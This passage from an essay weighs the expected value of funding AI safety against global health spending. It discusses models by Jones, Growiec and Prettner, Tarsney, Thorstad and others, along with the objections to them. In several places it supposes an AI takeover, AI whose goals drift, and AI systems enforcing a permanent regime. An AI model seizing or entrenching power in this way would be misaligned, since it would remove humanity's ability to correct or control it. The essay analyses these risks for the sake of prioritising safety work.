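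Modest changes restore the case for spending. If the risk is 5%, the median among surveyed AI researchers, the corrected left side is 1.5. The risk function may also understate how much small budgets reduce risk. It implies that the first billion dollars would be only about 40% more effective than the average billion in a whole year's GDP, but a sensible government would fund the cheapest and most promising projects first. Whether the first few billion are worth spending depends on how good those projects are, and Jones's model contains no information about them.

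Jones also uses an easier standard than a donor would. He compares safety spending with ordinary American consumption, and Americans pay millions of dollars to prevent one death among themselves. On his baseline values, the first $1 billion of safety spending saves about 900 lives worldwide in expectation, while the same amount spent on malaria nets would save 250,000. So even if a country should spend 1% of GDP on AI safety, it doesn't follow that a charitable donor should prefer AI safety to malaria prevention.

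### The price of certain safety

Growiec and Prettner arrive at much larger sums than Jones and conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". They calculate the risk of catastrophe from four probabilities. For a catastrophe to occur, transformative AI must arrive (p₁) and take over (p₂). It must also either have goals that conflict with human welfare from the start (p₃) or, if its goals start out right, fail to correct them as circumstances change (p₄).

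**p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄**

Setting all four probabilities to 50% gives a p(doom) of about 19%. Improving one of them can lower p(doom) by much less than the improvement itself, because the AI might never have arrived or taken over, and an AI with good initial goals can still go wrong later. If research lowered p₃ from 50% to 40%, p(doom) would fall from 18.75% to 17.5%, so p would be only 1.25 percentage points.

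Growiec and Prettner then ask what share of consumption a planner acting for humanity would give up every year, forever, to replace a risky AI with one that is certain to be safe. The planner would give up 87.5% to avoid a 10% chance of extinction at the moment of takeover. Even if p₃ and p₄ are only 1% each, the planner would give up at least 10%.

Unlike Jones, they don't model how the risk removed depends on the amount spent. The planner's payment removes all of the risk, so p equals the baseline risk. The 87.5% is the most that a guarantee of safety would be worth, and nobody can offer one. A research programme that removed a hundredth of the risk would be worth far less.

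The 87.5% figure is also less drastic than it looks, because consumption in the example behind it grows by 30% a year after the takeover. After about seven years, the eighth of consumption that people keep is more than everything they consumed at the start. The figure is therefore not the share of today's economy that should go to safety.

In another calculation, they find the largest chance of immediate extinction that the planner would accept in return for the faster growth. The result depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 1, the planner accepts up to 45%. With a coefficient of 1.5, which they consider realistic, the limit is 0.28%, because very high consumption then adds little to the value of being alive. This difference comes entirely from V, since the calculation doesn't include the chance of making AI safer.

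### A cost-benefit case for governments

Shulman and Thornley propose that the US government fund a set of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters over ten years. The AI part is research on making systems safe and on the rules and institutions that should govern them. They expect the whole set to cost less than $400 billion and to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people.

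That reduction is worth 181,500 American lives in expectation. Shulman and Thornley value each life at $7 million, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, and discount the total by 7% a year for ten years. This leaves $646 billion, well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans already alive, so the benefits exceed the cost even if the government counts only them. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that reduction, the department's main figure of $11.8 million a life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

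The case depends on the claim that the measures would reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. With Shulman and Thornley's most cautious values, the break-even reduction is 0.06 points. They support the 0.1 figure with a thought experiment rather than evidence about each measure. They ask the reader to imagine a huge set of worlds like ours that differ in whatever we are uncertain about, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. That seems plausible for the measures combined, because they start from a total risk of about 1.85% per decade and the measures would need to remove only about a twentieth of it.

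It is harder to say whether the AI measures would be worth their cost by themselves. They account for at most $10 billion of the total, and most of the benefit could come from the pandemic measures. On the same cautious values, $10 billion is well spent if it lowers the risk by 1 in 65,000. If the risk of an AI catastrophe is about 1% per decade, as Shulman and Thornley's sources imply, the money would have to remove about one part in 700 of that risk. Under Jones's baseline function, $10 billion lowers the risk by only 1 in 900,000, about a fourteenth of what is needed. Good safety research is therefore easily worth funding if it can remove even 1% of the danger, but not if Jones's function is right.

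For someone campaigning for such a policy, p also includes the chance of persuading the government. Shulman and Thornley are optimistic about this because US agencies have had to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations since the Reagan administration, and the policy would apply the same method to a neglected subject. They concede that voters find catastrophes hard to imagine and that politicians gain little by preventing them. But they argue, without giving a probability, that committed campaigners could put the subject on the agenda and would have a good chance of succeeding.

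## The view that the probability of success is negligible or cannot be supported

Every estimate so far in favour of AI work includes a guess about how much the work achieves. Some sceptics think a careful person should sharply lower such guesses. Others think nobody has the evidence to give a figure, or that competition will determine how AI develops regardless of what a small group does.

### Why a rough estimate should shrink

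Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a mathematical case for distrusting expected value estimates in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He imagines someone who could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but who also guesses wildly that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. If that person took the guess at face value, they should let the child drown and spend the money on research.

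BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, avoids this kind of mistake. It adds ten imaginary reviews at the site's average, 3.66 stars, to each beer's real ones. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars scores 4.70.

Estimates of charities have no count of reviews, so Karnofsky uses the likely size of the error instead. He starts from a prior, which is a probability distribution for how much good such actions do, before anyone looks at the estimate. Suppose that the prior is normal (bell-shaped), with mean m and standard deviation σ, and that the estimate X has a normal error with standard deviation s. Dario Amodei, who now heads the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for GiveWell:

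**adjusted value = (m/σ² + X/s²) ÷ (1/σ² + 1/s²)**

This is a weighted average of the prior mean and the estimate, with less weight on whichever is less certain. If m is 0 and σ is 1, the formula reduces to X ÷ (1 + s²). An estimate of 10 with an error of 1 then has an adjusted value of 5. With an error of 10, the adjusted value is about 0.1.

Suppose the error is as large as the claim, so the true value could easily be zero or twice the estimate. The adjusted value becomes X ÷ (1 + X²). A claim of 1 is worth 0.5, a claim of 10 about 0.1, and a claim of 100 about 0.01. On this model, a mugger who threatens more people deserves less attention. This result depends on the error growing in proportion to the claim. If the error stayed at 10, a claim of 100 would be worth ten times as much as a claim of 10.

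Karnofsky therefore distrusts discounting an estimate by a round factor. Someone who thinks an estimate that an action is worth X has a 99.99% chance of being worthless still values the action at X/10,000, and a large enough X will overcome the discount.

Choosing among many estimates adds to the problem. As *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains, the option with the highest estimate is usually worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased, because people tend to pick an option whose error was favourable. If ten options are all worth nothing and the estimates have a standard error of 1, the best-looking option will seem worth about 1.5 on average. A donor who surveys many causes and picks AI because its estimate is highest should expect it to be worth somewhat less than that estimate.

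### How much depends on the prior

Karnofsky's prior is a normal curve, which falls so quickly that a value of 10 is about 5 × 10²¹ times less likely than a value of 0. The prior therefore practically rules out very large successes before anyone presents evidence. Yet such successes do happen, since the eradication of smallpox saved many millions of people when most charitable acts help a few.

In a comment on Karnofsky's essay, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that estimates need adjusting but denied that a normal prior suits cases like Pascal's mugging. He also rejected a log-normal prior, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve and very large values are less rare. Yet even a log-normal prior changes the result. If the prior and the estimate are equally uncertain on the logarithmic scale, the adjusted value grows with the square root of the claimed value. A claim a million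 times larger then has an adjusted value a thousand times larger, so the adjustment greatly reduces the larger claim's advantage but does not remove it.

The width of the prior also matters. Another reader, David Barry, assumed that an estimate of $100 per life saved for treating a parasitic disease described one of the best 5% of such charities. If most charities' cost-effectiveness varies over a ten-thousandfold range, the typical charity spends about $4,500 per life saved. If the range is only tenfold, it spends about $260.

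For an AI effort, a simple prior is that the estimate is either about right or worthless. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for $1 billion is 4,000 times the value of bed nets if 10¹⁴ lives are at stake, so AI work has the higher expected value unless the chance that the estimate is right is below 1 in 4,000. Karnofsky would object that this is just another discount by a round factor. But his steeper correction assumes that larger estimates are less precise, and much of this one's size comes from the number of lives at stake. People estimate that number separately from p, and the part of it that counts people now alive is known fairly precisely.

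When the stakes are ordinary, shrinkage therefore applies almost entirely to p, and Karnofsky's case for shrinking p is strong. Wiblin's figures for a team of five researchers should certainly come down. Nobody can calculate by how much, because nobody knows how often comparable efforts succeed, and Karnofsky says he cannot usefully state the right prior for charities. He wants independent lines of evidence that agree. In his model, a single estimate of 10 with an error of 10 shrinks to 0.1, but a hundred such independent estimates averaging 10 would shrink only to 5.

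### The leverage penalty

Robin Hanson, an economist, proposed a reason for doubt that doesn't depend on the quality of the estimate. If one person decides the fate of N people, only about one person in N can be in that position, so your chance of being that person, before looking at any evidence, is about 1/N. Multiplying this by N gives about one life, however many lives the mugger promises to save. Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) calls the 1/N factor a leverage penalty.

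When applied to AI, the penalty seems to cancel the astronomical stakes completely. If the future could hold 10²⁴ people, the prior odds are about 10²⁴ to 1 against any one person's work deciding whether those people exist.

Yudkowsky tests the idea with a story about a stranger who offers to save a googolplex lives for $5. (A googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros.) You refuse because of the penalty. The stranger then tears open the sky, but you still refuse, because no evidence that a human brain can take in would overcome odds of a googolplex to one. A few days later, a colleague shows you simple equations that fit all the telescope data on dark energy and imply that our descendants could create a googolplex people. You have to reject the physics too. Yudkowsky calls someone who reasons this way a Pascal's Muggle, after the people without magic in the Harry Potter books.

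The penalty is far less severe for the numbers used in arguments about AI. Yudkowsky supposes that the reachable universe could support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that about 10¹¹ humans have lived so far. He puts the prior chance of being one of those early humans, with so much depending on them, at roughly 10⁻⁶⁸, which is about the chance of correctly guessing 226 coin flips in a row. Looking around your room gives you enough evidence to overcome those odds, because almost none of the universe's later inhabitants would see a room like it on Earth. The remaining improbability is small. If 10,000 people ever make a major contribution to saving the future, they are one in 10 million of those early humans, and a job in the field is good evidence of being among them.

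A sceptic can answer that most beings who see such a room live in simulations of the past. Yudkowsky considers 10²⁰ simulated lives for every real one. That ratio would divide a person's expected influence by 10²⁰, but the result could still be large.

Yudkowsky's story rules out only a leverage penalty that no evidence could overcome. He still finds no better candidate than combining the leverage penalty with a penalty for complicated hypotheses, though he considers the problem unsolved. For ordinary stakes the penalty is even easier to overcome, since odds of 8 billion to 1 are about the odds against 33 coin flips all landing heads. The head of a leading AI company has evidence that strong of holding unusual power over other people's lives, while a small donor does not. In either case, the penalty concerns a person's position in the world, not whether a particular project would work, which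 is where the evidence for p is weakest.

### The objection from invented numbers

The figure for bed nets comes from measurements of malaria and of what the nets cost to distribute, while the figure for AI work is based on a guess. Critics of longtermism object that expressing both as lives saved per $100 hides this difference. They add that, with no data to constrain the inputs, a supporter can adjust them until AI work ranks higher, and that someone else could use the same method to rank another cause above AI work by imagining a still larger danger.

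The history of Greaves and MacAskill's paper gives these critics some support. An earlier draft put the number of future lives at 10¹⁵, and the main estimate in the 2021 version is a billion times larger. Both versions used a p of 1 in 100,000 for $1 billion of AI work. Given that p, their conclusion holds with either number, but an estimate of future lives that can change this much between drafts is not much like a measurement.

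In *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), the journalist Dylan Matthews made a similar complaint about Bostrom's argument about minute reductions in risk. Matthews wrote that a $1,000 gift to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, might lower the risk of extinction by 10⁻¹⁷ or only by 10⁻⁶⁶. With 10⁵² future lives at stake, the first figure means 10³⁵ lives saved in expectation, and the second means practically none. He didn't believe that anyone understood the risk well enough to say which was right.

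Scott Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) that people can confidently reject 10⁻⁶⁶, the probability that Matthews had offered as a reasonable guess for the donation. He imagined a researcher who is about to switch on a dangerous superintelligence when, in the same second, a tornado carries him off, a meteorite strikes him, and terrorists blow him up. The researcher has also won the lottery twice in a row, and the 2016 election has ended in an exact tie between Trump and Sanders. Alexander multiplied rough probabilities for these events and got 10⁻⁶⁵, ten times Matthews's figure.

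Alexander argued that numbers need not be accurate to settle a question. He cited an estimate by 80,000 Hours that a typical doctor adds 4 years of healthy life to patients each year, while donating a tenth of a $150,000 salary would add 300. Even if the first figure were fifty times too low, the donation would still do more good.

This is a good answer to anyone who grants astronomical stakes, because a risk reduction of 10⁻¹⁷ is then more than enough. It is much less useful when the stakes are ordinary. If success would save 8 billion people, $1,000 given to AI work does as much good as $1,000 spent on bed nets only if it lowers the risk by about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. A reduction of 10⁻¹⁷ is about three million times too small, and comparing it with tornadoes and lottery wins doesn't show that it is too pessimistic. Alexander also pointed out that astronomers know the yearly chance of a giant asteroid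 impact fairly well, and that it is far above 10⁻⁶⁶, but that chance is a baseline risk, not p.

Many supporters of AI work never relied on Bostrom's argument. *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* notes that MIRI had disowned arguments from tiny probabilities years before. A week after its first reply, Slate Star Codex addressed sceptics who put the chance of human-level AI this century at one in a million or less. The forecasts that Growiec and Prettner collected make that figure very hard to defend.

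A donor who declines to estimate p must still decide where to give. One who chooses nets either acts as though p were below the break-even point or follows a rule of preferring measured benefits to guesses. That rule is defensible, and Karnofsky's formula shows why it often works, but it disfavours any attempt to prevent something that has never happened, because nobody can run trials on such attempts.

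### The argument from competition

A sceptic can accept all these estimates of the danger and still think small groups have no influence over it. The sceptic argues that the pressure to race, which Jones described among AI companies, also applies to states. Any company or state that becomes more careful falls behind, and a less careful rival takes its place. A small group cannot persuade all of them at once, so its probability of success is close to zero.

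Suppose that five companies each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is 41%. If a safety group makes one company's systems completely safe, that chance falls to 34%, so p is nearly 7 percentage points. But if the precautions slow that company down and its investors move to an equally risky newcomer, the chance returns to 41%, so p is zero.

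The argument applies most strongly to precautions that slow a company down or drive away customers. If a safety method also makes a product more reliable, competition gives every company a reason to adopt it. Rules that bind all companies, or an agreement between governments, would ease the pressure to race, because a careful company would no longer fall behind. But a small group would need influence over governments to bring these about, and that influence may be just as hard to get.

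In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) responded to people who had told him that developers would rush to build AI that acts on its own so they could gain power before their rivals. He answered that developers in such a hurry would not use a theory of safe design, since it would slow them down. He thought the right response would be security measures that stop people from launching unsafe systems.

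The argument would gain support if a company dropped a burdensome precaution when a rival gained on it, or if a rival soon released an ability that another company had held back. Evidence against it would include a precaution spreading from one company to its competitors, or a rule that slowed all the companies at once. In each case, someone would also have to show that a small group made the difference. People on both sides cite the record of past attempts.

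### How Karnofsky came to fund AI work

GiveWell (2010) regarded the risks and benefits of AI as enormous, but did not think that the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) was a strong opportunity for donors. Karnofsky explained why in 2012. The institute hoped to develop a theory for giving a very powerful AI a goal consistent with what humans want. He thought that switching on such an AI would have a more than 90% chance of leading to disaster, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the design, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

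Karnofsky also accused the institute of ignoring a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. A tool works out a plan and shows it to the user, who decides whether to follow it, as Google Maps does with a route, whereas an agent carries out the plan itself. He expected advanced AI to take the form of tools by default, and feared that the institute was steering people towards agents. He also gave a probability above 90% that the institute's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant.

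The expectation about tools now looks mistaken, since companies build agents and compete to make them more independent. His doubt about the theory looks better supported, because today's leading systems learn from data and feedback, and their developers do not write out a goal for them in mathematical form.

Karnofsky also had doubts about the organisation. It had few impressive endorsements and little output that outsiders could judge, and in 2009 it lost $118,803 to theft, when its annual budget was $541,080. He concluded that its work would most likely have no effect, and that any effect would increase the danger. When supporters answered that the goal was important enough to justify supporting the work even if its chance of success was tiny, he called this a form of Pascal's mugging and noted that the organisation's most prominent people also rejected the argument.

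In the same essay, Karnofsky still described reducing the risk of global catastrophe as a fairly promising area for philanthropy, and advised interested donors to set money aside for better organisations. In a conversation published by Open Philanthropy (2014), the foundation that grew out of GiveWell, he told Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's director, that his team would soon have briefly studied every global catastrophic risk. Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of the MIRI supporters he had met relied on the argument from a tiny chance, and that for some time he had thought this was his main disagreement with them.

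He became chief executive of Open Philanthropy, which by 2021 was the main foundation funding AI safety and policy. According to Alignment Forum's *Holden Karnofsky*, he left in April 2024 to work on the international security risks of AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. His work on AI is consistent with his argument about shrinkage. His 2012 criticism was of one organisation's plan and record, and a donor who accepts his formula can still fund an AI project if there are good independent reasons to think it will work.

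## The view that the estimate depends more on how long the effect lasts

A shaping effort can work exactly as planned and still change little in the far future. A government might ban an unsafe kind of AI, a later government might lift the ban, and a century later the world might be much as it would have been without the ban. The washing-out objection to longtermism is that the effects of nearly all efforts to do good fade like this. If this objection is right, V is far smaller than the number of possible future lives, because an effort benefits only the people who live before its effect disappears.

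In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney turns this objection into a calculation. He considers efforts to put the world into a better state in the hope that it will stay there. Such an effort has great long-run value only if the new state is much better than the alternative, people can make it more likely, it lasts, and the alternative would also have lasted. The final condition is easy to overlook. If a good institution would have appeared fifty years later anyway, founding it now gains only fifty years of its benefits, even if it lasts a millennium.

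Tarsney gives several reasons to doubt that people can meet these conditions on purpose. In Philip Tetlock's research, the accuracy of political experts' forecasts fell towards chance about five years ahead, but stayed above it. Nobody has a comparable set of forecasts that look more than a century ahead, and few people in history are known to have foreseen the effects of their actions even that far ahead. He thinks the main obstacle is ignorance rather than lack of power, because someone who knew the chances of every consequence of every action could write a book telling the world's leaders what to do, with enough new science in it to persuade them to obey.

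### The cubic growth model

Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health work in poor countries would yield about 10,000 quality-adjusted life years, each equal to one year in good health. The other option is research to prevent an existential catastrophe, and his example is research on pandemics, not AI. He counts none of its benefits in the next 1,000 years, only the increase in the chance that civilisation still exists at the end of them. From then on, he supposes, people settle other stars, spreading outwards from Earth in every direction. The expected value of the research is

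**EV = p × ∫ [vₑ + vₛ × n(st)] × e^(−rt) dt**

where time t runs from 1,000 years from now until the last stars burn out, about 10¹⁴ years later. The terms are:

- **p** is the increase in the probability that civilisation exists when the count begins.
- **vₑ** is the value of civilisation on Earth per year, which he sets near today's level, at 6 billion life years.
- **vₛ** is the value per year of each settled star, which he sets at 300 million life years.
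- **n(st)** is the number of stars within the distance st that settlers have covered by time t. Their speed, s, is a tenth of the speed of light. The volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius, so the number of stars grows with the cube of time, which gives the model its name.
- **e^(−rt)** is the probability that nothing has cancelled the effect by time t.

The rate r is the expected number of cancelling events per year. One kind is a later catastrophe that destroys the civilisation the research saved. The other is the appearance of a new civilisation, perhaps from another species on Earth or from another star, that would have taken humanity's place if humanity had died out. After either event, the state of the world no longer depends on whether anyone did the research. If r is 0.0001, or one event every 10,000 years on average, the effect has a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years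 and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 100,000 years.

To find p, Tarsney first asks what everyone could achieve together. If humanity devoted all its working time for the next 1,000 years to surviving that long, he thinks it could raise its chance of doing so by at least one percentage point. Five billion people working 40 hours a week for 50 weeks a year supply 10¹³ hours, or 10¹⁶ over the whole period. With $1 million one can hire ten people for a year, which buys 20,000 hours, or two trillionths of the total. If every hour helps equally,

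**p = 2 × 10⁻¹² × 0.01 = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, or 1 in 50 trillion.**

Tarsney thinks this figure is almost certainly far too low, because early work should achieve more than later work, and the first hours spent on a neglected problem should achieve more than the last. But his calculation uses no information about any particular project, and he grants that someone could argue for an even smaller number if the world is too chaotic to steer.

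He calculates the value of the research for a wide range of rates instead of trying to estimate r, and he counts the value of the public health work as 1.

| Cancelling events per year (r) | Value of the research | Time by which 99% of the value has accrued |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0000012 | 542 years |
| 0.001 | 0.00034 | 10,000 years |
| 0.000135 | 1 | 74,000 years |
| 0.0001 | 3.3 | 100,000 years |
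| 0.00001 | 33,200 | 1 million years |
| 0.000001 | 47 million | 5.6 million years |
| 0.0000001 | over 1 billion | 83 million years |
| 0.00000001 | 449 billion | 1 billion years |

Cutting r from 0.0001 to 0.00001 multiplies the value by 10,000, while a tenfold rise in p multiplies it only by ten. An effect that lasts ten times as long gives settlers ten times as long to travel, so they reach a thousand times as many stars, and each star also contributes for ten times as long. In mathematical terms, the integral of t³e^(−rt) over all future time is 6/r⁴. So for as long as the settlers remain inside the Milky Way, and their stars contribute far more than Earth does,

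**EV ≈ constant × p ÷ r⁴.**

The relation weakens once the settlers have filled the Milky Way, after about 1.3 million years, because stars are much sparser beyond it.

The research and the health work are equally good at an r of 0.000135, a risk of about 1.3% per century. Because of the fourth power, changing the other numbers has little effect on this break-even rate. A draft of the same paper (Tarsney 2019) compared the research with cash transfers worth 3,000 life years, instead of health work worth 10,000, and the break-even rate was 0.000182. Switching to the health work, which is more than three times as good, lowered the rate by only a quarter. Raising the rate tenfold would require a p 10,000 times higher.

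On this model, r also accounts for more of the spread in the estimate than p does. Tarsney is fairly confident that r is below 0.01 and sees no clear reason to rule out values as low as 10⁻²⁰. Within that range, lowering r from 0.01 to 10⁻⁸ changes the estimate by a factor of more than 10¹⁷, while replacing his p with an optimistic but reasonable value changes it by a factor of 10⁶ to 10⁷.

### When p matters as much as persistence

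The fourth power comes from space settlement. Tarsney's second model, which he calls the steady state model, leaves settlement out and keeps the value per year constant until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in about 500 million years. Unless r is extremely small, the formula then reduces to

**EV ≈ p × vₑ ÷ r.**

If people never settle the stars, a tenfold cut in r has the same effect as a tenfold rise in p. With the original p, the research is then worth more than the health work only if cancelling events happen less often than about once in 80 million years. Tarsney finds this very demanding, since another intelligent species might evolve on Earth sooner. Even if r were zero, the research would be only six times as good as the health work. But if $1 million buys a 1 in 10 billion chance of success, and civilisation on Earth produces a hundred times as much value per year as it does now,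 the research is worth more even with r as high as 0.006. So whether persistence counts for more than p depends on whether people will ever settle the stars.

p also includes some of the uncertainty about persistence. Tarsney measures p 1,000 years from now, so anything that cancels the effect before then lowers p, not r. If a safety team prevents an AI catastrophe in 2035, that counts in his model only if civilisation also survives the rest of the 1,000 years. At a constant risk of 1% per century, the chance of surviving ten centuries is 90%, but at 20% per century it is 11%. An estimate of p that covers only this century therefore needs to be lowered before it goes into his formula.

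Nobody knows r, and Tarsney thinks it is a mistake to use a single value for it. Suppose someone thinks space settlement has a one in a thousand chance of happening and that, if it happens, there is a one in a thousand chance that r is one in a million or less. In the table, the research is worth 47 million times as much as the health work at that rate. Multiplied by the combined chance of one in a million, the research is still worth 47 times as much. A person can therefore expect the effect to fade within a few thousand years and still find that the research has the higher expected value. Uncertainty about r also makes the expected rate fall over time, because a civilisation that has already lasted a million years probably has a low r.

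On this reasoning, the estimate is proportional both to p and to the probability that the future is very durable, so doubling either one doubles the result. However, nearly all the value comes from a chance of about 2 in 10²⁰ that the research succeeds and the future is that durable. Tarsney concludes that longtermism passes his test if people are willing to act on such small probabilities, but he is uneasy about that condition.

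### Thorstad's three corrections

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), David Thorstad argues that the usual calculations overstate the value of reducing risk. He first corrects them by using the risk in each century instead of the total risk over all of history. Bostrom's example of a tiny risk reduction assumed that humanity would last another billion years on Earth. Thorstad points out that for humanity to have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting that long, the risk per century must average no more than about two in a million, while several well-known estimates for the present century are 15–20%. People alive now may be able to lower the risk in their own century, but they have little control over the risk in distant centuries.

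The second correction is to include background risk, the danger from everything the effort does not address. A biosecurity programme may save someone from a pandemic who then dies in a nuclear war. The third is to estimate how many people will exist, rather than how many a planet or galaxy could hold.

Thorstad shows the combined effect of the first two on an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They considered a $250 billion programme that cuts the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% of its level, and assumed that Earth would otherwise support 10 billion people at a time for a million years. At the highest risk they used, 2% per century, the programme costs about 12 cents per year of life saved. Thorstad then adds a total risk from all causes of 20% per century, which raises the cost to $50. If the programme lowers biological risk only in this century, the cost rises further,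 to $250. His benchmark for the best health charities is about $100 per year of life saved, so the programme goes from nearly a thousand times as cost-effective as those charities to less than half as cost-effective.

The result depends heavily on the background risk. If the total risk is 1% per century, half of it biological, the programme costs $50 per year of life even when it helps only in this century, and it is again more cost-effective than the charities. People who want more money for reducing existential risk therefore weaken their case if they describe the danger as permanent.

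Applied to AI, the same correction makes p important again. If the risk in every century is 20%, a civilisation that survives a given danger can expect to last about five more centuries, which is 50 billion lives at 10 billion per century. Greaves and MacAskill's p of 1 in 100,000 for $1 billion then saves an expected 500,000 lives, twice as many as spending the money on bed nets. If p were a third of that, bed nets would save more. If the risk is instead 1% per century, AI work saves 40 times as many expected lives as bed nets, so the estimate of p would have to be more than 40 times too high to change the choice.

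Thorstad's third correction is demographic. Fertility has fallen below the replacement level in most developed countries, and he cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which it settles at 1.66 births per woman worldwide. In that case, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even without a catastrophe. That is close to the 25 billion lives at which AI work and nets are equally good, given Greaves and MacAskill's p. Thorstad admits that such projections could be wrong, and they provide little information about digital minds. He notes that people could program digital populations to value expansion, and these populations might then fill far more of the available space than humans would.

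He also reruns Tarsney's model with more realistic assumptions about settlers. A new colony might need 1,000 years to become crowded enough that people want to leave, and the next star is about five light years away. Settlement then advances at 0.5% of the speed of light, a twentieth of Tarsney's figure, and the break-even r falls from 0.000135 to 0.0000145. At the slower speed, settlers reach only 1/8,000 as many stars by any given time, but because of the fourth power, the break-even r falls only about ninefold.

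In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) replies that these corrections remove only a few zeros from an enormous number. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity can ever reach a state with almost no risk of extinction, perhaps with the help of advanced AI, and a 10% chance that, if an effort prevents one catastrophe, nothing else destroys humanity before it reaches that state. Preventing the catastrophe is then worth about a hundredth as much as it would be if safety were guaranteed. If the future could hold 10³⁰ people or more, a reduction of that size does not change the choice. The blogger adds that a civilisation lasting only 10,000 years might produce enormous value if it had good enough technology.

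The reply exposes a weakness in models that apply one constant risk to every century, since they leave out the safe cases that contain nearly all the long futures. Even if the hundredfold loss cuts Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate from 10¹⁴ lives to 10¹², their p still makes AI work 40 times as good as nets. With Tarsney's p, scaled up to $1 billion of spending, AI work would save only 20 lives in expectation. The argument therefore needs either a far larger future or a p well above Tarsney's lower bound.

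A reader of Bentham's Bulldog objected that the case now rests on more assumptions. At first it required only that a dangerous technology threaten a large future. Now it also requires that the same technology, in the right hands, be able to eliminate nearly every other danger, and people who doubt that superintelligence is possible have no reason to accept this. Another reader thought that settling several star systems would be a better source of safety, because hardly anything could destroy them all. But Tarsney notes that settlement protects well against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but may do little against hostile superintelligence or engineered diseases.

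### Whether AI is an exception

Greaves and MacAskill answer the washing-out objection with the idea of a persistent state, one that tends to last for an extremely long time once the world is in it. If two persistent states differ in value, and people today can affect which one the world enters, the difference they make does not fade. Extinction is the clearest case because it cannot be reversed. In their scenarios, an AI takeover or an entrenched dictatorship would also persist, although people or other minds would still exist.

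An effort doesn't have to last long to affect which state the world enters. Suppose a licensing law for advanced AI is repealed after ten years. If strong AI arrives in the ninth year and the law keeps an unsafe system from taking power, the repeal a year later may not matter. But the law may have achieved nothing if strong AI arrives in the twentieth year. For AI policy, then, when the decisive events happen may matter more than how long the policy lasts.

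The argument that AI could cause lock-in starts from why past regimes ended. Rulers died and their successors had other aims, soldiers refused orders, subjects rebelled, and foreign powers invaded. An AI system does not age, and its owner can make exact copies of it and check them against the original. A ruler with AI soldiers and police would need far fewer people to cooperate, and a world government would have no foreign enemies. Such a government might outlast any regime in history if its AI systems kept enforcing the same rules without error.

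Lock-in could also make a good outcome permanent. Thorstad describes keeping existential risk low as a problem of coordination between generations. Each generation would have to make sacrifices mainly for people not yet born, with almost no way to punish a later generation that refused. An AI system that enforced safety rules indefinitely would solve this problem, but it would need much the same powers as a permanent tyranny.

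Such a system might not keep its aims fixed. Copying a program exactly preserves its instructions, but the system must apply them to situations its makers never imagined, and if it goes on learning, it may come to interpret them differently. It is also possible that no single power would win. If several states had comparable AI, each would have to keep adapting to the others, which could lead them to abandon their original goals. Finally, a government on Earth could not supervise colonies many light years away and would have to rely on copies that it couldn't correct for years.

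Lock-in is also a matter of degree. A regime with a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending each year (r = 0.001) would last 1,000 years on average, longer than almost any in history. But in Tarsney's first model, with his value of p, this rate makes the research worth only about 1/3,000 as much as the health work. To have a good chance of lasting a million years, a regime would need an r below one in a million, and neither history nor experiments with present systems can show that a regime would be that stable.

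The good outcome has to last as well as the bad one. Suppose an AI takeover would be permanent, and a safety effort prevents one this year but leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance of a similar takeover in each later year. The effort then gains about 1,000 years of free civilisation on average, or 100 billion lives at 10 billion per century. That is a large gain, but it is a thousandth of Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate. To gain more, the effort would have to help people reach a state in which such takeovers are no longer a threat.

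Many who work on AI safety believe that such a condition is possible. The time of perils hypothesis is that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Thorstad thinks that anyone who believes present risk is high must accept this hypothesis to claim that reducing the risk has astronomical value. Aligned superintelligence is one proposed route to lasting safety, because it could help people detect and prevent other dangers. But Tarsney observes that people a century ago could not have imagined most of the risks that now worry us most. So even if we expect known dangers to pass, that is only weak evidence that total risk will fall. The argument from uncertainty requires only that the hypothesis deserve some credence. It is plausible enough for that, but nobody has shown that it is likely.

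### Surviving and flourishing

The formula in *Beyond Existential Risk* also counted improvements to the future of people who avoid a catastrophe. The research group Forethought uses "flourishing" to mean the share of the achievable value that survivors realise. The expected value of the future is the chance of surviving multiplied by flourishing.

Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of surviving and survivors would realise 20% of the best achievable value on average. The expected value of the future is then 18% of the best achievable. Eliminating the risk of extinction would raise this to 20%, while increasing the share of value that survivors realise from 20% to 30% would raise it to 27%. That share has more room for improvement because the chance of survival is already close to its maximum.

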